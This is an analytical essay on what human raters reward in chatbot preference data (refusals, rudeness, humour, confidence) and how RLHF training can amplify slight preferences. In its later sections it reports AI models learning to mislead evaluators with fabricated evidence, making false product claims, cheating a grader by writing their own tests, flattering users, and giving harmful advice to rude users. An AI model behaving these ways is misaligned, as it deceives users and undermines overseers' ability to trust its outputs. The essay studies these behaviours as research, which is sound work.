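The 31-point penalty for refusals is the largest effect Movva found for any feature on LMArena. Findeis and colleagues found an even larger penalty there, with refusals winning only about 13% of the time. The results probably differ because the two teams counted refusals differently. Movva's feature was active in 16% of pairs, which may include half-hearted or partial refusals, while Findeis and colleagues used Gemini, which labeled a refusal in only 7%. The teams also used different selections of votes.

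On LMArena, avoiding sexual or intimate descriptions lowered a reply's win rate by 14 points. This effect persisted when Movva and colleagues allowed for refusals, and when they removed the 8.8% of pairs in which a reply explicitly refused. Some voters therefore seem to have preferred sexual content to a tamer answer, not just to a refusal. But another feature, which GPT-5 described as producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, raised the win rate by only 1 point. A short phrase never describes a feature completely, so the 14 points don't measure exactly how much voters value sexual content.

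Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same preference using a different method in *EvalTree*. They had a language model label the skill that each LMArena prompt tested, sorted the prompts into a tree of increasingly narrow skills, and ranked 64 models at each branch. At one branch, supposedly about inclusive and ethical communication, the small models Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B ranked far above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. That branch contained many toxic requests, and voters had tended to prefer models that answered them to models that refused.

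Raters in other datasets penalised the same behaviour. Replies that engaged with violent or illegal requests did 14 points worse in HH-RLHF, and replies that fulfilled harmful requests did 34 points worse in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety research. In MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, replies that refused won slightly more often than they lost.

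Much of this contrast probably comes from the raters' different roles. On LMArena, the person who typed a request also votes on the answers, and has no duty to consider anyone else. For people who judge replies for a safety dataset, part of the job is to reject harmful ones. This difference can carry over into reward models trained on the ratings. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on LMArena votes chose correctly only 8.9% of the time on the safety part of a standard test, where guessing would score 25%. Relabelling the clearest cases raised its score sharply.

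### Obedience and mischief

None of this shows that voters like a chatbot with a will of its own. In one published LMArena example, a user asked for an interview with the sole survivor of a plane crash, who rubs a bloated stomach and calls the memory of the other passengers "juicy". A chatbot that replied that it didn't feel comfortable producing that kind of content lost to one that wrote the scene.

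The chatbot that wrote the interview scene may have broken its operator's rules, but it did so by following the user's instructions. The chatbot that refused gave its own reason for not complying. If voters rewarded signs of agency, the refusal should have benefited, but any benefit was clearly too small to make up for the missing scene. The result doesn't show that voters dislike agency either, because a refusal also leaves them with nothing to read.

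A better test of mischief would involve something the user didn't request, such as an insult at the end of a recipe. Preference datasets contain few obvious examples, and the methods described here don't separate them from the rest. Movva and colleagues built their features from the replies alone, since including the prompt barely improved predictions on average. Their features therefore don't distinguish a requested joke from a joke in answer to a medical question, although only the second is likely to be a transgression. The prompt does seem to matter on HH-RLHF, where the researchers predicted choices better when they let the effect of a reply depend on the prompt.

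This problem also makes the popularity of humour on LMArena harder to interpret. Some of those jokes may have won because the user asked for something funny and the other chatbot's reply was dull. Similarly, some of the 70 offensive replies may have been roasts or villains' speeches that users had requested.

### Rude replies that win more often but score lower

PRISM recorded more than which reply people chose, so it can show what a choice alone leaves out. Its 1,394 participants, from 74 countries, began conversations about a topic they considered controversial, their own values or anything they liked. They saw up to four replies from different chatbots, scored each on a 100-point slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the highest-scoring chatbot.

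Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, used a Google tool to estimate how likely the opening prompts and replies were to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. They also measured qualities such as reasoning, respect and compassion, and adjusted for differences between chatbots, conversations and users.

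Toxicity raised a reply's chance of getting the top score but lowered its score overall. Converting the paper's coefficients in the usual way, a reply that was 10 percentage points more likely to be toxic had about 8% higher odds of getting the top score and about a 6% lower score. The paper gives 11% and 5%, using a rougher conversion. The effect on getting the top score was clear only in conversations about controversial topics.

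Both results can be true if rude replies divide people. Suppose ten raters all give a polite reply 60, while six of them give a rude reply 70 and the other four give it 10. The rude reply wins 60% of the comparisons, but its average score is only 46. Kyrychenko and colleagues also analysed the logarithm of the scores, which makes very low scores count for more. They don't test whether opinions split in this way, but they warn that training on paired choices may lose important details of what people think. A reward model fitted only to the choices in this example would learn to score the rude reply higher, but not how much four of the raters disliked it.

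People who wrote toxic prompts also rated toxic replies higher than other people did. This interaction (0.24) is smaller than the penalty for toxicity in the main analysis (0.66), which suggests that a hostile prompt reduces the penalty without reversing it. A toxic prompt was also the strongest predictor of a toxic reply, so at least some of the rudeness in PRISM was a response to the user's own tone, much as Microsoft said of Sydney.

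Scores also differed by age. Participants under 45 rated toxic replies lower than older participants did, which isn't what the swearing robot study would suggest. The two findings needn't conflict, because swearing after knocking over a cup differs from being rude in an argument about politics.

### Why the results disagree

Two analyses of the same dataset, PRISM, seem to contradict each other. Findeis and colleagues found that offensive replies won only 29% of the time, while Kyrychenko and colleagues found that toxicity improved a reply's odds of coming first.

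The results probably differ because the teams held different things constant. Rude replies often contain less reasoning, and reasoning and nuance were the best predictors of success in Kyrychenko's analysis. The comparison using Gemini's labels doesn't adjust for such differences, so its result also reflects the rude replies' other faults. Kyrychenko's analysis estimates the effect of rudeness when replies reason equally well, which is closer to a minimal pair but depends more on the statistical model. The teams also defined rudeness differently, since one asked which of two replies was more offensive and the other scored each reply separately.

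Ties can also change the results. Suppose 100 voters compare a toxic reply with a harmless one, and 50 choose the toxic reply, 25 the harmless one and 25 declare a tie. The toxic reply wins 50% of all comparisons but 67% of those with a winner. Movva's and Findeis's figures leave ties out. On a website that lets people say both replies are bad, leaving out ties excludes voters who disliked a toxic reply and liked a refusal no better.

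For PRISM, Movva and colleagues compared only the best-rated reply with the worst-rated one, treating the replies in between as ties. This sharpens the contrast but makes preferences look stronger than they would in a choice between two similar replies. It also gives extra weight to replies that people either love or hate.

Community Alignment, another of Movva's datasets, could hardly reveal whether raters like cheek, because its replies are fairly uniform in style. A single model wrote all four replies to each prompt, with instructions to vary their values, and they differ mostly in content, such as whether they recommend a luxury hotel or a cheap one. PRISM drew on 21 models, so its replies vary much more in tone.

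Individual words may also matter less than these lists suggest. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF and gave them four extra facts about each reply: its length, its toxicity, whether it refused, and how closely it matched the prompt. The models' ability to tell chosen replies from rejected ones rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each fact had only a weak effect by itself, but combinations of them mattered. The models relied more on safety and supportiveness in context than on isolated keywords, so a swear word might lower a reply's score a lot in one conversation and very little in another.

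### Do AI judges have the same tastes?

Developers now get much of their preference data from language models instead of people. If those models give informal responses lower ratings, people's liking for cheeky responses may affect training less than it once did.

In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs of replies as the human annotators. It favoured formal language more than the annotators did, with a strength of 0.17 compared with 0.10 to 0.13. If formality was relevant equally often for every judge, the more formal reply won about 64% of the time with experts, 67% with non-experts and 73% with GPT-4 Turbo. The model also favoured long and heavily formatted replies more strongly than either human group did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI judges may follow simpler rules of thumb than people do, and that non-experts may follow simpler ones than experts.

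Humour, casual language, offensiveness and refusals are absent from the five largest gaps between judges. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the size of a gap depends partly on how often a trait is relevant. Humour was relevant in about 2% of MultiPref pairs, so even if people always chose the funnier reply and GPT-4 Turbo always rejected it, the difference in strength would be only about 0.04, below the fifth-largest gap of 0.06. Refusals were relevant in about 5% of pairs, so the judges could also disagree seriously about them without the gap reaching the top five.

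Tulu, a training mixture labelled largely by a language model, provides a little more evidence. Movva and colleagues found that replies in Tulu lost 12 points for a serious, humourless tone and gained 10 for fulfilling requests that violated content guidelines. An AI judge can apparently reward both playfulness and forbidden content. But replies without imaginative storytelling also lost 12 points, which suggests that many prompts asked for fiction, so humourless replies may have lost points for not following the instructions.

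AI annotators don't always agree on what counts as humour or casual language. When Findeis and colleagues compared GPT-5.3-Chat with the older GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash found almost no difference in humour (a strength of 0.03), whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 found a large one (0.46). For casual language in GPT-5.1-Chat, the two annotators gave 0.03 and 0.63. The researchers checked Gemini's labels against those of two human readers, both co-authors of the paper, but only for ten traits. Gemini's labels for refusals matched the human labels well, but the check did not cover humour, casual language or offensiveness, which the results on cheek depend on.

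### What nobody asked the raters

All of these results are correlations. Movva's and Findeis's estimates don't control for which model wrote each reply, so jokes may have won on LMArena because better chatbots wrote them. Kyrychenko and colleagues did control for differences between chatbots, but no statistical adjustment can account for every way a rude reply differs from a polite one.

The more serious gap for the agency explanation is that none of these analyses includes a rating of how much agency people attributed to the chatbot. The closest substitutes are replies in which the chatbot draws attention to what it is or claims something like a life of its own.

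Raters did prefer replies that didn't mention being an AI. In PRISM, such replies gained 8 points, and replies that avoided the phrase "As an AI" gained 5. In Tulu, replies that referred to being an AI lost 20. Raters, or the models that stand in for them, may like to imagine they are talking to a person. But they may instead dislike the refusals and disclaimers that "As an AI" often introduces. In PRISM, a refusal to give an opinion on a controversial topic lost 14 points by itself.

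Replies that showed signs of an independent mind did no better. PRISM replies that asserted definite opinions lost 8 points, and those that used the first person and shared personal experiences or opinions gained only 2. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that replies with personal stories were less likely to come first and received lower scores. On Reddit, comments that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance gained 10 points, although general advice without anecdotes also did well. PRISM's participants may have found personal stories hard to believe from a chatbot, whereas a Reddit user could have lived through them.

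## Do raters reward bluffing?

A chatbot's story about its childhood fools few people because people know it never had one. Other bluffs are harder to spot, and raters tend to reward the confident manner that makes them convincing, probably because confident answers look correct and get to the point. There is much less evidence that raters enjoy the audacity of bluffing.

### Three kinds of bluff

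A chatbot shows unwarranted confidence when it states a guess as fact. It makes a false claim of ability when it offers to do something it can't, such as look up tomorrow's trains without an internet connection. It can also deceive someone on purpose in a way they may enjoy, as when it raises on a weak hand at poker. The poker bluff is the closest to the cheating robot, because it pits the chatbot against the other player and suggests that it wants to win. But poker allows bluffing, so it is hardly a transgression.

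Preference data are better for studying some kinds of bluffing than others. Researchers can count how often raters prefer the more confident answer, but to tell whether the confidence was unwarranted, they also need to know the truth and what information the model had. False claims of ability are easier to identify, since a developer knows what its chatbot can do, although the rater may not. Playful deception is almost impossible to study this way, because collections of questions and answers contain few games, and a record of the winner doesn't show whether the rater saw through the trick. The nearest evidence comes from robots such as the ice cream seller. People enjoyed its feints but trusted it less, though that experiment measured ratings rather than choices.

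### Confident answers win and hesitant ones lose

Findeis and colleagues found that, of the 40 traits they studied on LMArena, confident statements were among the five most encouraged (strength 0.10) and acknowledging limits or uncertainty was among the five most discouraged (−0.05). The table converts their results into win rates and shows in brackets the share of pairs in which the trait distinguished the two replies.

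| Reply that | LMArena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes more confident statements | 62% (43%) | 65% (22%) | 61% (44%) |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | 41% (27%) | 53% (14%) | 48% (36%) |
| Is more factually correct | 68% (30%) | 76% (14%) | 76% (26%) |
| Gives conclusions without full reasoning | 37% (2%) | 24% (2%) | 28% (4%) |

Raters in all three datasets favoured confidence, although they disagreed about jokes, slang and refusals. They did not consistently punish doubt. Outside LMArena, admitting a limit made almost no difference, so a developer could probably train a chatbot to admit what it doesn't know without losing many votes from raters like those.

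We can learn little about unwarranted confidence from these results, though, because the AI annotator, Gemini, often judged the more confident reply to be more correct as well. Raters may have preferred the right answer. Findeis and colleagues warn that Gemini may exaggerate this overlap, and its judgments of correctness were unreliable. When Gemini and human readers both saw a difference in correctness between two replies, they agreed on which was more correct only 64% of the time.

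Confidence is hard to label too. When both of the study's human readers thought one reply was more confident, they picked the same reply 67% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. AI annotators can even disagree about which model is more confident. Gemini rated GPT-5.1-Chat less confident than GPT-4o (−0.12), while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it much more confident (0.44).

Movva and colleagues report larger penalties for hesitation. In HH-RLHF, replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question did 14 points worse, winning about 43% of the time. On LMArena, replies with cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers and hypotheticals, did 21 points worse. On Reddit, definitive answers did 8 points better.

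These features mix doubt with evasion. "Probably Tuesday, but check" and "I'm not sure what you mean" both express uncertainty, but only the first helps. The difference may matter, because in PKU-SafeRLHF a definitive answer gained 9 points over hedging or refusing, yet tentative wording by itself gained 3. Both figures are uncertain, since only 7 of the 16 features in that dataset predicted choices significantly.

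Movva's analysis also leaves out questions with objectively correct answers, which are exactly the ones on which a bluff could be checked.

### Bluffs that lose

The only direct evidence on false claims of ability is weak: replies that claimed they could generate images lost 3 points on LMArena. Only 7 of the 22 LMArena features were significant, and 11 had larger effects than this one, so the loss may well be due to chance. The result is best read as showing no clear advantage from the claim. This bluff is also unusually easy to catch, because a user who asked for a picture can see at once that there isn't one. A false claim to have checked a source or run a calculation might do better with raters.

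PRISM's raters penalised both definitive opinions and refusals to give any. They also marked replies down by 10 points for expressing uncertainty instead of answering. Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters wanted the chatbot to engage with the question in a balanced way. The 61% win rate for confident statements in the same dataset may be consistent with this, since a reply can be confident about the facts of an abortion law without taking a side on abortion.

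The bottom row of the table is also some evidence against the idea that raters like bluster. Stating a conclusion without full reasoning is about the closest thing to bare assertion in these lists, and replies that did this lost in all three datasets. Such replies were rare, however, and may have lost because they were short.

### The HUMAINE study

A better test would score how well an answer's confidence matches its grounds (its calibration). Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) comes closest to this. It continues the project in which Petrova's team found that most comparisons ended in a tie on trust. Participants pick an overall winner from each pair of models and also compare the two on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics. By June 2026 the study covered 51 models and 23,707 people in Britain and the United States, who had cast 50,769 decisive votes.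 Language models scored the conversations on 14 features, and Prolific compared those scores with the votes.

Better calibrated answers were slightly less likely to win. After Prolific adjusted for each model's overall strength, an advantage of one standard deviation in calibration multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 0.91, so it would win about 48% of the time against an otherwise equal rival. An answer one standard deviation better at achieving the user's goal would win about 56% of the time. If the effects are additive, an advantage of about 0.4 standard deviations in achieving the goal would offset the disadvantage of better calibration.

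With so many votes, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The scoring is a bigger worry, because a language model often can't determine from the conversation alone whether a claim is true. It may score answers as well calibrated mainly because they hedge, in which case 0.91 would reflect raters' mild dislike of hedging. Prolific describes the result as a bias towards "claims that confirm what people want to believe". Calibration scores can't show that, since an overconfident answer can just as easily be one people don't want to believe.

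Prolific recruits people for research and AI evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human judgments are valuable and hard to replace. One of its main findings is that no method it tried could predict raters' choices from the conversation more than about 66% of the time, which serves that interest. The calibration result reflects less well on the raters, but it also supports the case for the more refined measures of human taste that Prolific is developing. Prolific doesn't release the conversations, to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't rescore them.

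### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Even a mild preference for confidence could matter if training amplified it. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, and they cite earlier work in which training on that dataset made models more overconfident. Other researchers have tested whether such training makes people worse at spotting mistakes.

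The best-known experiment is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on LMArena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

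Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, although the outputs were hardly more correct. The share of wrong story answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the reward model built for the task and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the LMArena reward model. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The model that answered story questions had learned to pick evidence selectively or make it up.

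Later work has cast serious doubt on how much of this came from human feedback. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given no story at all. Since neither the model nor the reward models had the information needed to identify the right answer, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

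A repeat of the story experiment with the LMArena reward model used a newer model, full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original it stayed near 50%. With the newer model but the original cuts, accuracy barely rose, but it no longer fell as the reward increased. Part of the original result may therefore have depended on the older model.

The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. This is a fair point about realism, since raters often can't check an answer, but those judges had other help that the reward models lacked. Chandna's team did not repeat the programming experiment, the tests with human evaluators or the version with the task-specific reward model. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment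 shows how strong that incentive is.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect in a different experiment, where a shopping assistant could see a product's features but the customer could see only the price. In 1,200 cases the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, in 1,200 it did not, and in 1,200 the assistant had no information. The table shows how often the assistant, a version of Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

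| What the assistant's data showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the data supported about 73% of the assistant's positive claims. Afterwards they supported only 39%.

Liang and colleagues also asked whether the model had become mistaken or merely indifferent to the truth. They estimated its belief in each statement from the probability it gave to the answers of a multiple-choice question, and calculated the correlation, r, between these beliefs and its claims. Their "Bullshit Index" is

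BI = 1 − |r|

If r, the correlation between a model's claims and its beliefs, is near 1, the claims follow the beliefs, so any errors are honest ones. If r is near −1, the model systematically claims the opposite of what it believes, which amounts to lying. An index near 1 means that r is near 0, so claims and beliefs have little to do with each other. Training mostly changed what the model claimed rather than what it believed. A measure like this could help distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate bluff in a game, which preference data can't do.

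The shopping experiment is evidence about how reward affects behaviour. The reward was immediate satisfaction, and a customer who hasn't yet used a product can be satisfied with a false description of it. Such a customer need not like bluffing, and would presumably be annoyed to discover the bluff.

### Character, competence or a straight answer

Raters could choose a confident answer because it seems to come from a definite character, because it looks competent, or because a direct answer is more useful. Only the first reason would support the hypothesis about agency.

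A preference for useful replies best explains the penalties for hesitation, since they fall most clearly on replies that don't answer. HH-RLHF's annotators also preferred direct advice to a clarifying question, by 7 points. Wen's evaluators seem to have rewarded apparent competence. They earned more for judging correctly, so they presumably accepted wrong answers because they believed those answers were right.

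The evidence that raters reward bluffing as a sign of personality is weaker. Prolific reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, got top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but ranked in the bottom half for preference. It says these models seem careful and clinical, while people prefer a response that "feels alive". Answers that a language model scored as more engaging won more often, even after controlling for how well they achieved the user's goal. But an answer can be engaging without being overconfident, and Prolific did not measure whether people attributed agency to the models.

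An explanation of raters' choices can sound right without helping to predict them. Prolific had a language model look at those choices and suggest reasons for them, one of which was that the winning answer committed to a recommendation. When the model scored the conversations for these features again without seeing who had won, adding the scores made predictions 1.4 points worse. Prolific's report still suggests that close contests depend partly on whether an answer commits to a recommendation, but its blind test doesn't support this.

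An experiment could separate the three explanations by asking when the Eiffel Tower opened and varying only the manner of the reply.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Evasive | "Sources differ on the exact opening date." |
| Hedged | "Probably in 1889, but I'm not certain." |
| Plain | "The tower opened to visitors in 1889." |
| Swaggering | "1889, and I'd bet my last volt on it." |

If raters only want a straight answer, the three replies that give a year should do equally well and beat the evasive one. If they take confidence as a sign of competence, the plain reply should beat the hedged one, but not among raters who already know the date. If they like the character, the swaggering reply should beat the plain one even among raters who know the date, and perhaps even when the year is wrong.

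People other than the voters should rate how competent each reply seems and how much agency it suggests, because people who like an answer tend to rate everything about it highly. In HUMAINE, a single overall impression accounted for 65% of the variation in the five ratings.

None of the studies described here makes this comparison. Movva, Findeis and Prolific analysed answers that differed in many ways at once, while Wen's evaluators judged whether an answer was correct, not which of two they preferred. The experiment would be cheap, but researchers would need about 3,500 decisive votes for each pair of versions to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as HUMAINE's penalty for calibration.

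## Could preference training turn a slight taste into a habit?

Training can turn a rater preference into a frequent habit even when the preference is so slight that it takes thousands of votes to detect. The votes set the scores, and training then makes high-scoring responses more common, so a small, steady advantage can grow. How common the habit becomes depends mainly on how far the developer lets the chatbot drift from the model it started as.

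### From a 52% preference to a 36% habit

Developers usually don't train for reward alone, because a chatbot that chases a flawed score too hard can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, so training tries to maximise

average reward − b × KL

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the drift. It is the average of ln(p/p₀) over the new model's responses, where p is the probability that the new model gives a response and p₀ is the probability that the starting model would give it. The weight b sets how heavily training penalizes drift.

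To find the best compromise, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from response A to response B. For each unit moved, the average reward rises by rB − rA, and the penalty rises by b × [ln(pB/p₀B) − ln(pA/p₀A)]. At the optimum no such move helps, so the two amounts must be equal for every pair of responses. This gives

p is proportional to p₀ × exp(r/b)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to study why chatbots agree with users who are wrong, but the formula applies to any feature of a response. If a cheeky remark adds d to the score of any response and changes nothing else, training multiplies the odds of a cheeky response by exp(d/b).

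Suppose raters choose the cheeky response 52% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a d of ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. The table shows how often a model that starts out cheeky in 1% of its responses would be cheeky after training, both for this preference and for a 55% preference.

| Penalty weight b | Cheeky responses if raters prefer them 52% of the time | Cheeky responses if raters prefer them 55% of the time |
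|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 36% |
| 0.02 | 36% | 99.6% |

If the developer had retrained the model once on the winning response from each pair, a 52% preference would have raised the rate from 1% to about 1.04%. The rest of the increase comes from optimising for the highest score. Raters compared two responses at a time and were never asked how often a chatbot should tease, so none of them voted for one that teases people in a third of its answers. A joke that wins narrowly the first time may be tiresome by the tenth, but a reward model that scores one response at a time can't account for the repetition.

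### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes unlimited preference data and training that reaches the exact optimum, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real systems have neither. Developers often stop training early, which leaves the habit weaker than the formula predicts. The effect of b also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a developer multiplies every score by ten and leaves b unchanged, the model can drift as far as it could with a tenth of the penalty.

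A strong penalty would keep the habit small, but it also limits improvement. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a small model on programming problems with a grader that it could fool by writing its own meaningless test. Without a penalty, the model learned to cheat in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on its instructions, and even instructions that forbade cheating didn't stop it. With a penalty of weight 0.05, it never cheated, but its accuracy under the instructions used in training rose by only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 7.4 without the penalty. A developer who wants the larger gain has a reason to choose a small b.

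The assumption that cheek always adds the same amount is also unrealistic, since some jokes are much better than others. Suppose plain responses score 0, nine in ten cheeky remarks fall flat and score −0.1, and the tenth is very funny and scores 0.3. Cheeky responses then score worse on average, and training with b = 1 makes them slightly rarer. But training with b = 0.1 multiplies their odds by 2.3, because the exponential gives so much weight to the best ones. Most of the cheeky remarks are then funny, which is a fairly good outcome if the reward model can tell which ones are.

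### What has to be true for the habit to grow

First, training can amplify a trait only if the responses it compares differ in that trait. If the starting model never teases anyone, raters have no teasing to reward. Even if the model teases in 1% of its answers, a trainer who samples eight answers to each question will find a teasing one for only about 8% of the questions.

Rarity also makes the taste hard to learn. Shapira and colleagues point out that only mixed pairs, where one response has the feature and the other doesn't, can create a difference in reward between responses with and without it. At a 1% rate, 100,000 random pairs would include about 1,980 mixed ones. Even if raters were completely indifferent to cheek, chance could easily give cheeky responses 51.1% of the wins in a sample that small. If the reward model learned this lead as a real preference, training with b = 0.02 would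 raise the chatbot's rate of cheek from 1% to about 8%, even though no rater had a taste for it.

The reward model must also learn to score the feature higher, and a narrow majority of wins doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a cheeky answer wins 55% of the time against each of nine plain answers to the same question, but only 10% of the time against a tenth, which is excellent. With equal numbers of comparisons, it wins 50.5% overall. Yet its score is slightly lower than the average score of the ten plain answers, because the heavy loss to the tenth affects the average gap more than the nine slight wins do.

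To test whether real reward models have such tilts, Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the winner more likely to agree with the user on the questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less likely to on the rest.

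This is good evidence that a bias in the reward predicts the direction in which behaviour will change. But it concerns flattery, and nobody has run the same test with teasing or swearing. Training can also change behaviour more than choosing the best of several responses does. Picking the best of 16 could raise the frequency of a behaviour from 1% to at most 15%.

### The update that flattered people

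The habit also develops only if no other reward opposes it. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when an opposing reward gets weaker. The new version, released on 24 and 25 April, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

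A small change in the weight of one reward could make training encourage flattery instead of discouraging it. In a hypothetical example, user feedback adds 0.10 to the score of a flattering response and the main reward subtracts 0.12. The total is −0.02, and with b = 0.02, training cuts the odds of flattery by almost two-thirds. If the developer reduces the weight of the main reward by a quarter, it subtracts only 0.09. The total becomes 0.01, and the same training raises the odds by about 65%.

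Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company launched the update, then changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

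Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more flattery than training on ratings from independent raters, since people may favour an answer that shares their mistake. OpenAI's explanation is consistent with this conjecture but can't confirm it. The company changed several things at once and called its account an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

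The episode is the clearest case of user feedback helping to spread behaviour that the operator didn't want. The update broke OpenAI's published rules for its models, which discourage sycophancy, and users at first seemed to like the result. But the behaviour wasn't wilful. Rewarding agreement discourages insults and cheating, and a chatbot trained that way would probably be rude only to users who wanted rudeness.

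### Two versions of the same model

Two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick show how much style can differ between closely related models. Meta released the public version on 5 April 2025, around the time an experimental version was competing for votes on LMArena. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the prompts that the experimental one had already answered, then compared the responses using the same strength measure they had applied to raters' choices.

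| Trait | How much LMArena votes favoured it | How much more the arena version showed it |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.75 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 | −0.03 |

All four differences go in the direction that LMArena voters favoured. Voters mildly preferred longer responses, but the arena version was more verbose in at least 97% of the pairs. It was also much more enthusiastic (0.95) and less formal (−0.37).

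We would expect this pattern if Meta had tuned the experimental version to please voters, but the comparison can't show how Meta trained it. The strength measure counts how often one response is longer, not how much longer it is, so 0.97 doesn't mean that training amplified the preference sixfold. Enthusiasm and long answers also aren't transgressions. The informality comes closest, but these figures don't show whether the arena version teased anyone.

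### When raters disagree

Raters favor jokes and slang in some preference datasets and disfavor them in others. Suppose a developer combines two equally large datasets, and raters choose cheeky responses 52% of the time in one and 48% in the other. If the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of user by their prompts, the preferences cancel out and cheeky responses get no extra reward.

If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, perhaps because one types in lower case and the other in full sentences, it can learn both tastes. With b = 0.02 and a starting rate of 1%, it would be cheeky in 36% of its responses to the first group and 0.02% to the second. The average would be 18%, even though the raters as a whole were evenly split.

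Models can learn to behave badly with only some users. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character started to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model did the same in 16% of conversations where a user turned rude, but never when the user stayed polite. A model trained without those 100 stories gave harmful advice to rude users less than 1% of the time.

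The researchers deliberately wrote the pattern into the stories, and the model learned from examples rather than raters' choices. Still, ordinary preference data could contain a similar pattern. PRISM participants who wrote hostile prompts were also more tolerant of hostile replies, so a reward model could learn to score rudeness higher when the user is rude first.

### How the goblins got out

Training can spread a habit beyond the audience that rewarded it. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and those of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

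The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the creature mentions were concentrated in responses from the "Nerdy" personality, a user-selected option that instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

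Instructions to be playful could explain some of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The comparison pointed to the Nerdy reward, which favoured the responses with creatures in most of the datasets.

OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Proportions can mislead, since a rare habit is still rare after it doubles. But the formula would give an equal proportional rise if training had multiplied the odds of a goblin mention by the same factor everywhere.

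Some of the model's own responses then became examples for later training, which could strengthen the habit. When OpenAI searched the examples used for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction telling Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

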